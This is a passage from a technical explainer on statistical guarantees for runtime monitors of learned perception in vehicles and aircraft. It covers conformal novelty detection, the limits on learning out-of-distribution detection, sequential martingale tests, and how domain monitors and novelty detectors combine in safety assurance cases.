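A few hundred independent situations would be enough to show that a poor monitor's miss rate was close to 77%. The large samples are necessary only for monitors that seem good enough to use.

Successive video frames do not count as independent situations. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, roughly the length of one landing approach. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for automated driving, explains that whether errors are independent depends on their cause. Interference from rain may affect each measurement separately, but an oncoming car with an unusually reflective surface will cause the same error for as long as it is in view.

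Images of the same runway have a similar problem, and Ducoffe and colleagues warn that generating thousands for each runway would make them less independent. The 2,212 test images come from 79 runways, about 28 per runway. If a monitor's misses depended mainly on the runway's appearance, the test would amount to only about 79 independent trials, and a monitor that missed nothing in the test could still have a miss rate of 3.8%. If the misses depended on sun glare or dirt on the lens, approaches to the same runway on different days could count as separate trials.

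*LARD 2.0* covers about 980 runways. With no misses on any of them, the upper limit on the rate of misses that depend on the runway's appearance would fall to about 0.3%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about three times as many runways.

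## What does a silent novelty detector guarantee?

An engineer can set up a novelty detector so that its false-alarm rate has a known limit. No similar procedure limits its miss rate unless the engineer also specifies what the novel inputs are. The detector's silence is therefore only weak evidence that an input is familiar.

### Conformal p-values

The limit on false alarms comes from *conformal inference*, a family of statistical methods that compare a new score with scores from held-out data. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain how to apply it to almost any detector. The engineer fits the detector to one set of familiar inputs and then calculates its scores on *n* other familiar inputs, called the *calibration set*. If higher scores are more suspect, the *conformal p-value* of a new input *x* is

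*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1).

The detector raises an alarm when *p*(*x*) is at most a chosen level *α*, so a familiar input causes a false alarm with probability at most *α*.

For example, if two of 99 calibration images score at least as high as a new image, the new image's p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. The detector raises an alarm at a level of 5% but not at 1%. At 1%, it raises an alarm only if the new image scores higher than all 99 others. If the new image is a familiar one, each of the 100 images is equally likely to have the highest score, so this happens one time in 100, or less often if images can tie for the highest score.

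The argument uses only the ranking of the scores, so it holds however the detector computes them. With *n* calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so flagging an input at the 1% level requires *n* to be at least 99, and the 0.1% level requires at least 999.

A p-value of 0.4 means that roughly 40% of familiar inputs score at least as high. Many novel inputs might get the same score, so the p-value is not the probability that the input is familiar.

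### Exchangeability

The guarantee requires the new input to be *exchangeable* with the calibration inputs, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition, as Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because if the first card is an ace, the second is less likely to be one.

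Images of the same runway resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable with an image of a runway the detector has never seen. Dario and colleagues' 1,458 validation images came from only five runways. If an engineer picked one image at random from each, their scores would be exchangeable with the score of a randomly chosen image of a new runway from the same population, but the p-value could never fall below 1/6. One image from each of the roughly 980 runways in *LARD 2.0* would allow p-values as low as about 0.1%. Even then, a real photograph would not be exchangeable with computer-generated calibration images.

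*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) applies these methods in a self-driving simulation and reports very few false alarms and short delays. Newer methods, including the one in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026), still rely on a similar assumption.

### An unlucky calibration set

The limit *α* applies on average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, but the engineer has only one. With 99 calibration images and a level of 1%, the alarm threshold is the highest calibration score. The actual false-alarm rate exceeds 3% if none of the 99 scores falls in the top 3% of scores for all familiar inputs, which happens with probability 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5%.

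A larger calibration set reduces this risk. Bates and colleagues show that the actual rate follows an exact beta distribution. With 1,600 calibration inputs and a level of 1%, the actual rate still has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

Novello and colleagues checked this variation on photographs of house numbers. They divided the images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, set the level to 10%, and measured the actual false-alarm rate for each set. The rates varied around 10% as the theory predicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. They recommend correcting AUROC and false-alarm rates for this chance variation, so that certification is unlikely to rely on figures that are too optimistic.

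An engineer can also make the threshold stricter. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a way to choose a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below a target with a chosen confidence. With 1,000 calibration inputs, to be 90% confident that the rate is at most 1%, the detector must raise an alarm only when the p-value is at most 6/1,001, instead of 10/1,001. It will then miss more novel inputs.

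### False alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate of 1% per image can be far too high for a vehicle. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, give ten frames per second as a realistic rate for a perception module in automated driving. That is 36,000 frames an hour, with 360 expected false alarms.

This expected number is the same whether or not the alarms cluster. If they came in three-second bursts, the 360 flagged frames would form 12 bursts, which is still too many if the car stops or hands over control each time. Reducing the rate to one flagged frame an hour would require a level of 1/36,000 and at least 35,999 exchangeable calibration inputs.

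### Why misses have no limit

The conformal guarantee holds even for a useless detector. A program that ignores the image and uses a random number as its score would meet the 1% limit on false alarms, but it would miss 99% of novel inputs.

An engineer who has examples of one kind of novelty can use the ranking argument to limit missed detections instead of false alarms. Given 99 foggy images, the detector could raise an alarm whenever a new score is at least as high as the fifth-lowest foggy score. A new foggy image that is exchangeable with the 99 would then have at most a 5% chance of being missed. But the engineer can no longer choose the false-alarm rate, which depends on how many clear images score that high. The 5% limit applies only to that kind of fog, not to smoke or a cracked lens.

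Whatever score a detector uses, its designers must specify which novel inputs it should detect. Zhang and colleagues proved that every detector that scores one input at a time does no better than chance against some novel distributions. This holds even if the score is computed from the exact training distribution, as long as different inputs can share a score.

For example, the runway novelty detector would miss an upside-down camera, because inverting an image doesn't change its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. It would flag inverted images exactly as often as upright ones. A detector that uses a network's features might detect the inversion, but it would fail to detect other changes.

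### Can a detector learn from familiar data alone?

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues studied when more training data would eventually solve the problem. They consider a collection of possible pairs of distributions, one familiar and one novel. Detection is *learnable* for the collection if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector as the number of examples grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair.

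Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if the collection includes every possible pair of familiar and novel distributions, unless the algorithm has only one possible rule for separating familiar from novel inputs. The difficulty is that the two distributions can overlap. If the same hazy image can come from either one, the best detector accepts it when novel inputs are rare and flags it when they are common. The training examples are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

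Excluding overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for pairs that have no inputs in common, under three assumptions about the available detectors:

- For every input, at least one of them would flag it.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs they can accept.
- They have a finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how complex a set of rules is.

A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable. Fixed-size neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, so the result applies to many practical detectors.

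Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that the problem remains even if the algorithm can choose any detector and can improve at a different rate for each pair. They also disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper, using a set of rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. If novel inputs always take the same value, the rule that excludes that value is perfect. But even after a million training examples, almost every number is still unseen, and the data don't show which unseen number is the novel one.

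Their result also shows that if a share *r* of inputs is novel, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below *r*(1 − *r*) for every pair without overlap. When one input in ten is novel, this limit is 9%, compared with an error rate of 10% for a detector that never raises an alarm.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Detection becomes learnable when the familiar or novel data are suitably restricted. Garov and Chaudhuri show that one sufficient restriction is that every novel input lies more than a known distance from every familiar one. The detector accepts any input within that distance of a training example and flags the rest. It catches every novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

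Filling that region can take very many examples. If an input is a single measurement whose familiar range is six times the required distance, three well-placed examples are enough, because each covers that distance on both sides. If an input has ten measurements, each with the same range, covering even 90% of the region would take more than 20 million examples.

The assumption of a gap is reasonable for telling house numbers from animals, but not at the edge of an operational design domain, where the image changes gradually as the aircraft drifts out of the landing cone.

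Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for distributions that do not overlap and have sufficiently smooth densities. In some of these cases, the algorithm succeeds and stops once it has enough examples, but an engineer cannot know beforehand how many that will be, because no fixed number is enough for every pair of distributions. If the size of the familiar region has a known limit, the number can be set in advance, both for smooth densities and for data with a gap.

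Fang and colleagues show that detection is also learnable if there is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the algorithm can choose from nearly every possible rule. The number of possible digital images is finite, but too large for any training set to cover a meaningful fraction of them.

Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic and suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as gaps. For a vehicle, that explanation is useful only if engineers can show that the novel inputs the vehicle will meet also have those properties.

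### What an alarm or silence means

Suppose one situation in 1,000 is out of domain, and a novelty detector flags 60% of those situations and 1% of the rest. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 situations.

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| In-domain | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,059 | 98,941 | 100,000 |

The probability of being out of domain is already low before the check, at 0.1%. It rises to 5.7% (60/1,059) after an alarm and falls to 0.04% (40/98,941) after silence, but the detector still misses 40 of the 100 out-of-domain situations.

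In general, silence multiplies the odds of being out of domain by

miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate).

In this example, the factor is 0.40/0.99, or about 0.40. For the runway novelty detector used to monitor the landing cone, it is 0.77/0.82, or about 0.94, so its silence would hardly change the odds.

The chance that a vehicle is out of domain when the detector is silent also depends on where the vehicle is. If one situation in ten were out of domain, for example on a foggy coast, that chance would be 4.3% for the detector in the table. This is about 100 times the earlier figure, although both of the detector's error rates are the same.

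### What silence does support

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* notes that developers often assume that training, test and operating data all come from the same distribution. A silent detector gives some support to this assumption, and therefore to using error rates measured on similar test data. It does not show that those rates are low or that the network's current answer is right. The runway network was wrong on 19.9% of the test images that the novelty detector accepted, so an engineer should expect about one wrong answer in five when the detector is silent.

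Missed novel inputs matter more when the network is otherwise reliable. Let *e* be the network's error rate on familiar inputs that the detector accepts, and let *m* be the share of accepted inputs that are novel. If the network is wrong on all the novel ones, its overall error rate on accepted inputs is

(1 − *m*)*e* + *m*.

If *m* is 0.04%, it hardly changes an error rate of 19.9%, but it raises an error rate of 0.01% to about 0.05%, five times the rate measured in testing.

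### When inputs depend on each other

Ten consecutive silences may be only slightly stronger evidence of being in domain than one, because the ten frames cover only one second and look nearly the same. If the detector misses fog in the first frame, it will probably miss it in the other nine. If the silences were independent, they would multiply the odds of being out of domain by about 0.0001 in the example with 100,000 situations.

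Calibration data have the same problem. An hour of driving provides 36,000 frames, but perhaps only one kind of weather and a few kinds of road. A p-value calculated from those frames could be badly wrong on the next trip.

Combining p-values can fail even when the new inputs are independent, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues demonstrate this with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 log *p* over all the inputs and raises an alarm if the total is too large. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5% in large samples. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. They also derive a correction.

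*CODiT* (Kaur, 2022) presents a detector for sequences that checks whether data change over time as the training data did. It uses Fisher's method to combine the results of several independent conformal detectors, which gives a guarantee on false alarms.

Conditions can also drift slowly away from the calibration data. A detector calibrated in June may have a different false-alarm rate in December, when the sun is lower and the trees are bare. Drift can also reduce the number of alarms. The density model trained on animals and vehicles assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to images like those it was trained on, so a detector that flagged low density would flag almost none of the house numbers. Nearly all their p-values would be close to 1, whereas familiar inputs give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A test on the whole sequence can detect this pattern, but an alarm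 that checks one input at a time cannot.

### Tests over a sequence

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) develops such a test for robots that repeat a task. A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value, given its history, equals its current value. The test tracks a value that starts at 1 and behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that the inputs have changed. If they have not, the value is a martingale, and by Doob's inequality the probability that it ever reaches *C* is at most 1/*C*. An alarm threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of any false alarm during the whole run to 1%.

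A neural network places the bets by classifying data as new or old. If nothing has changed, it does no better than chance and is right half the time. Each correct answer multiplies the martingale by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54. These factors average 1, so the bets are fair. After a change, the network is right more often and the martingale grows. It takes at least 13 correct answers to reach 100.

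The guarantee requires the new data to be exchangeable with the old if nothing has changed. Hindy and colleagues therefore treat a whole episode, such as one trip down the runway, as a single unit. If each frame were its own unit, the network could tell new from old simply because the aircraft had moved.

The experiments tested the method on simulated images from an aircraft taxiing along a runway and compared it with an earlier method that builds martingales from conformal p-values. Some trials added noise to imitate a degraded camera, and others used images from a new airport. The table gives the average number of iterations before an alarm, over 100 trials.

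| Change | Learned martingale | Conformal martingale |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded camera | 14.92 | 38.10 |
| New airport | 21.73 | 62.80 |

Neither method raised a false alarm when nothing had changed. Hindy and colleagues also tested the images and the network's outputs separately to help identify the cause of an alarm. A noisy camera changes the images but not how far the aircraft strays from the centreline, while a new airport is likely to change both. Running both tests raises the limit on the chance of a false alarm from 1% to 2%.

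The published delays may underestimate how long it takes to detect a change that comes late, because in these trials the change was present from the start. While nothing changes, the martingale tends to shrink, since one correct and one wrong answer together multiply it by 0.79. After 100 unchanged iterations it would typically be about 0.000006, and reaching 100 would then take 44 correct answers in a row. Restarting the test regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart adds up to another 1% chance of a false alarm.

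A sequential test can detect a lasting change that single-input alarms miss, but it does not show whether the latest input is safe to use. It might reveal a deteriorating camera after 15 trips, but one closed runway in an otherwise normal series would probably not trigger it. The test also has no general limit on missed changes, because its martingale will not grow if its network cannot recognise the change.

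## What does a passed domain check guarantee, and what do the two monitors guarantee together?

A passed domain check is evidence that the system is operating under the conditions it was approved for. Engineers can then apply the error rate measured under those conditions, but the check does not show that the current output is correct. A novelty detector may catch some domain exits that the domain monitor misses, though engineers can rarely say how many.

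### Assumptions and guarantees

Safety engineers often divide a system into components and write a contract for each one. In the standard definition, given in *Pacti* (2023), a contract consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the component's behaviour. The component fulfils the contract if it keeps the guarantee whenever the environment meets the assumption. Arguing about a system this way is called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. For example, a contract for a perception network might guarantee an error rate of at most 0.1% while the vehicle is inside its operational design domain.

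In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, a run satisfies a contract if the contract's assumption implies its guarantee. This implication is true whenever the assumption is false, so a runway detector that draws random boxes in fog does not violate a contract that assumes clear weather.

The safety argument must separately show that the assumption holds. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. They found that the papers often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated those about neural networks.

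A *perception contract*, as described in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), gives the set of outputs that a perception component may produce in each state of the vehicle. Researchers have built such contracts from data and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. Each contract covers only a stated range of environmental conditions, so a proof that relies on a contract for dry roads in daylight does not apply in rain.

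A domain monitor can check this kind of assumption at runtime, within the limits of its sensors and its list of conditions. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) describes a similar limitation in conventional software. The monitor could check only a related assumption inside the application code, not the contract's assumption itself, so it could not detect every violation.

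A novelty alarm is harder to connect to a contract. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, note that it is unclear how much an out-of-distribution image of a stop sign undermines a guarantee that a car will not collide. They instead list the assumptions behind a safety proof and build a monitor for each one to estimate the probability that it holds. If a proof needs two independent assumptions, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95, the probability that both hold is about 0.93. In tests on a mountain car and an underwater vehicle, the combined estimates predicted safety violations better than the individual monitors did. A novelty score cannot be used directly in this calculation because it is not the probability that a particular assumption holds.

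Engineers can also place the assumption on the network's outputs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives the weakest condition that the outputs must meet for the rest of the system to stay safe, and monitors that condition. Such a monitor could catch a dangerous sequence of estimates on an in-domain approach, where a domain monitor should not raise an alarm.

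### An average can hide a bad condition

As with the cat and dog classifier described earlier, an error rate measured in tests applies in operation only if the mix of situations is similar, and a domain monitor does not check this.

Suppose a drone's domain includes both daytime and dusk. In testing, 99% of the cases are in daytime, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 1% are at dusk, with an error rate of 5%. The average is

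0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%.

An operator who flies only at dusk will have an error rate of 5%, about 34 times the average, even though every domain check passes. The domain monitor is working correctly, because dusk is in the domain.

A novelty detector may not help. If dusk images also make up 1% of the familiar images, a detector with a 1% false-alarm limit could flag all of them or none.

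Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, measured a similar effect in a YOLOv12 object detector. They used BDD100K, a collection of road images labelled by weather and time of day, and counted how many of the people in the images the detector found.

| Conditions | People in the images | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 58% |
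| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

The last figure is uncertain. If the 22 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 45%, and it should be wider if several of the people appear in the same image. Herd and colleagues use this case as an example of performance that looks adequate but needs more testing. That seems too generous, since even the top of the interval is well below the overall 65%.

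The CUBICS method divides the domain into combinations of conditions and gives the component a separate contract for each. Operational results update the estimate only for the combinations in which they may have occurred, so thousands of clear days do not make the estimate for fog look more certain. CUBICS then weights the estimates by how often each combination occurs.

This depends on recording the conditions correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as foggy dawn, the estimate for foggy dawn rose noticeably, because there were few real foggy-dawn results to dilute the mislabelled ones. A domain monitor that misclassifies the weather can therefore also distort the evidence about how well the network performs.

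*The missing link* proposes a similar weighting for safety cases. It splits the rate of dangerous perception errors by conditions such as rain or reflective surfaces, and multiplies each rate by how often the condition occurs. Weather records can supply some of these frequencies, but the frequencies vary from place to place.

Engineers can avoid estimating the mix by setting a limit for every condition. If the error rate is at most 0.2% in each condition, it is at most 0.2% in any mix, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The drone would fail this test at dusk, so engineers would have to improve the network or exclude dusk from the domain. The test cases must also be representative of each condition, since an error rate measured in clear dusk may not hold in hazy dusk.

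### Model fit, input quality and scope compliance

Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, describes a way of separating the reasons that a model's output might be wrong:

- *Model fit* covers the errors the model makes even under good conditions.
- *Data quality*, later called *input quality*, covers the additional errors caused by poor inputs, such as dark or blurred images.
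- *Scope compliance* concerns whether the model is being used where its developers intended.

For example, a network that recognises German traffic signs might confuse two signs in a sharp photograph (model fit), fail to read one in heavy rain (input quality), or be used on American roads (scope compliance). Its scope can also go out of date, as when Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017.

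The intended scope corresponds to the operational design domain. Kläs recommends checking its known boundaries with thresholds and using novelty detection for boundaries that designers did not know about or consider. Neither monitor checks whether the model is right about an ordinary image.

An *uncertainty wrapper* is software that applies this framework around a model without changing it. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) explains how the wrapper works. One part compares facts such as GPS position with the boundaries of the scope. Another measures things that affect input quality, for example with a rain sensor. A decision tree then sorts the situations inside the scope into groups with similar error rates, and separate test data give an upper limit on each group's error rate. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the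 medical domain* (2023) notes that the wrapper can use information the model does not receive.

In the drone example, a wrapper could put dusk in its own group and report an error rate of about 5% there instead of 0.149%. But the tree can also create abrupt changes in the estimates. A pedestrian detector's estimated error rate might jump when the distance increases from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tested five ways to smooth these jumps on simulated images. Averaging many trees gave the most promising estimates, but is harder to interpret than a single tree.

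### Including exits in the failure rate

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) turn the framework into a calculation for an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Their example is a network that detects stop signs on public streets in Germany. They allow it to miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and they want 99.99% confidence in the evidence.

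If the network were used only in Germany and the signs never changed, testing alone could show that it misses no more than 0.2% of stop signs. On 100,000 representative images of stop signs, it would have to miss fewer than 149. This limit is lower than 200, which is 0.2% of the images, to allow for the chance that the network does better on the test than it would in use.

The next table shows how other evidence changes the failure rate that the tests may allow. Each row adds to the ones above it.

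| Evidence | Highest failure rate allowed in testing |
|---|---|
| The network is never used out of scope | 0.20% |
| Out-of-scope use has a probability of 0.05% | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of failures inside the scope | 0.21% |
| A position check catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.25% |
| Up to 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

Kläs and colleagues count every out-of-scope use as a failure unless a monitor catches it. They do this because the possible inputs outside the scope are endless, so nobody can test a representative sample. The assumption is often pessimistic. The runway detector, for example, gave correct output on 78% of the test images from outside the landing cone, but those images were close to the boundary.

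The probability of out-of-scope use is a weaker part of the argument. Engineers can estimate it from records of where vehicles have travelled and how often signs change, but they usually also need expert judgement.

A simpler version of the calculation shows how much the domain monitor matters. Let *e* be the probability of failure in an in-domain situation, *q* the probability that a situation is out of domain, and *m* the share of exits that the monitor misses. Then

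failure rate ≤ (1 − *q*)*e* + *qm*.

Suppose the system fails in 1 of 10,000 in-domain situations, and 1 situation in 1,000 is out of domain.

| Share of exits missed | Upper limit on failures per 10,000 situations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 1.5 |
| 40% | 5.0 |
| 100% (no monitor) | 11.0 |

If the monitor misses 40% of exits, the limit would be 4 failures per 10,000 even with a perfect network. Improving the monitor would then help more than improving the network. The limit also depends on how often situations are out of domain. If 1 in 100 were, a monitor that missed 5% of exits would give a limit of about 6 failures per 10,000.

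The formula assumes that the system is safe after every alarm. If the fallback fails one time in 100, and the monitor raises false alarms in 1% of in-domain situations, those false alarms add another failure per 10,000 situations, which doubles the contribution of in-domain failures.

### How much does the second monitor add?

If the system reacts when either monitor raises an alarm, it misses an exit only when both monitors miss it. Its miss rate is therefore at most the lower of the two monitors' miss rates. Its false-alarm rate is at most the sum of their false-alarm rates. Both limits hold however the monitors' errors are related.

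If the domain monitor misses 5% of exits and the novelty detector misses 40%, the pair could miss between 0% and 5%. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 2%, and the limit in the previous example would fall from 1.5 to 1.2 failures per 10,000. But if the domain monitor's misses all involved conditions that do not affect the image, the novelty detector would probably catch almost none of them, and the limit would stay close to 1.5.

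The useful number is therefore the share of the domain monitor's misses that the novelty detector catches. Measuring it requires examples of those misses, and engineers who can describe them may be able to add a domain test instead. In their tutorial on runtime monitoring, Cheng and colleagues also stress that data from outside the domain is important for designing monitors rigorously.

Kläs and colleagues know of no reasonable way to justify a detection rate for advanced out-of-scope detectors, because engineers have representative data only from inside the scope. They recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence but doubt that they should count in a numerical argument. For a position check, however, engineers can estimate both how often vehicles cross a border and how often the check would detect the crossing.

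This is a sensible default for an open road, but engineers could still claim credit for a specific fault they can test, such as a defocused camera.

### Reading the four joint outputs

The next table applies the same rates to 100,000 situations. Each monitor also raises a false alarm in 1% of in-domain situations, and their errors are independent.

| Domain monitor | Novelty detector | In-domain situations | Out-of-domain situations | Chance of being out of domain |
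|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | 97,912 | 2 | 0.002% |
| Silent | Alarm | 989 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Alarm | Silent | 989 | 38 | 3.7% |
| Alarm | Alarm | 10 | 57 | 85% |

**When neither monitor raises an alarm**, the safety argument can use the error rate measured in tests under similar conditions, plus an allowance for missed exits from the domain (about 0.2 failures per 10,000 situations in this example). The system should still log the measured conditions so that engineers can notice if, for example, most flights take place at dusk. Engineers should also save and label a random sample of inputs, because the inputs that caused alarms don't include the cases both monitors missed.

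**Only the novelty detector raises an alarm.** The listed conditions appear to hold, but the test data may contain few inputs like this one. The overall error rate can still apply if such inputs are no more common in operation than in testing, but it does not apply to them as a separate group. In the example, 0.3% of these inputs come from missed exits, which could add 30 failures per 10,000, so a cautious system would use its fallback.

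Engineers should save the input, the network's output and the measured conditions, and find out what was unusual. A hot-air balloon may mean they need more training and test images, while a dirty lens needs cleaning. Wildfire smoke may mean the domain needs another condition, which the domain monitor must then be able to check.

**Only the domain monitor raises an alarm.** The in-domain error rate can no longer support the argument, even if the image looks ordinary and the output seems right. In the example, most of these alarms are false, partly because safety margins make a monitor raise an alarm before the limit is reached, but the system cannot identify which ones.

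The log should include the measured value, the limit and the age of the reading. Repeated alarms may mean that a sensor is faulty, the margin is unnecessarily wide, or the written limit is wrong. For example, a heavy cargo aircraft may exceed a take-off speed limit that the designers never meant to apply to it. Good results beyond the limit are a reason to consider widening the domain, but someone must first test and approve the new conditions.

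**When both monitors raise an alarm**, the vehicle is probably out of domain, and the argument supports no claim about the network's output. Engineers can use these cases to check their estimate of how often the vehicle leaves the domain. They should collect training data from these cases only if they plan to extend the domain or want the network to perform better after an exit.

The percentages depend on the assumption of independence. If the novelty detector caught none of the exits that the domain monitor missed, all five would be in the first row and none in the second. The actions for each row would stay the same.

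Records can also show that the domain is too wide. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes learning narrower limits for a self-parking car from simulation runs in which the car met the earlier limits but was still unsafe. During operation, a probability model then uses the measured conditions to update the system's confidence in its object detector.

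Someone needs to review limits learned this way. For rain at higher speeds, one of the paper's published rules accepts fog values up to about 2,615 and rejects higher ones. The paper's table of conditions measures fog by visibility in metres. If the rule uses the same measure, it would allow the car to drive in fog but not in clearer air.

### Testing the claim one condition at a time

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) developed a test of whether a performance target met under one condition is also met under another. They applied it to lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

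Four separately trained networks searched each lidar frame for cars. The system accepted a detection only if its uncertainty score was below a threshold. One score measured how much the networks' estimates of the car's position and size differed, and the other rose as their confidence that a car was there fell. The target was a limit on the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames.

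The test has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold using recordings from one condition, such as clear weather, so that the target holds there with at least 95% probability.
2. Apply the same threshold to separate recordings from another condition, such as rain.
3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average share of wrong detections in the second condition.
4. Compare the interval with the limit. The target is *applicable* if the whole interval is within the limit, *not applicable* if the whole interval is above it, and *not determined* otherwise.

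Patel and Jung used two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, with a separate set of networks for each. They transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far cars in each dataset, between clear weather and rain in nuScenes, and between the two datasets. These eight transfers, with two scores, three limits (1%, 5% and 10%) and five random divisions of the data, gave 240 results. There were too few frames to choose a threshold at two lower limits, 0.1% and 0.01%.

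Treating every frame as independent gave 168 results of either "applicable" or "not applicable". At the exploratory limit of 10%, thresholds often failed when transferred to far cars or to rain. At the stricter limit of 1%, only the transfer from nuScenes to KITTI, using the score for position and size, failed in all five divisions.

The transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so a car could meet the limit while ignoring most of the vehicles around it. Patel and Jung recommend a second target for missed objects.

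The rain results also show why a good AUROC does not establish that a threshold is safe. For the confidence-based score, AUROC was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain, so it separated right from wrong detections about equally well in both. But with the same threshold, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. Before any filtering, wrong detections were already more common in rain, and they were spread differently over the frames. AUROC reflects neither change. The rain recordings also came from different places and traffic, so rain may not have caused the whole increase.

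These results assume that frames are independent, but frames from the same recording are not. When Patel and Jung counted each recording as one unit, only 5 of the 240 results were decided. All five were applicable at the 10% limit. The data could not show whether any transferred threshold met the 1% target.

The datasets were too small. Even if no recording contains an accepted wrong detection, the method needs at least 299 independent recordings per condition to choose a threshold for the 1% limit and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight. A safety case that relied on ten conditions at once would need a stricter test for each, with 597 recordings instead of 368.

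If the result for a condition is not determined, Patel and Jung treat the condition as unverified and recommend recording more data. If the target is not applicable, engineers can choose another threshold for that condition, add a safeguard elsewhere in the vehicle or remove the condition from the domain. A separate threshold for rain would require a rain signal during operation, so the safety case would also have to allow for errors in that signal.

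As with monitors, showing that a condition is bad can take much less data than showing that it is good. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need about 1,500 independent dusk cases without an error to show that the drone's error rate was below 0.2%. At the actual rate of 5%, the first 100 cases would probably contain enough errors to show that the rate was above 0.2%.
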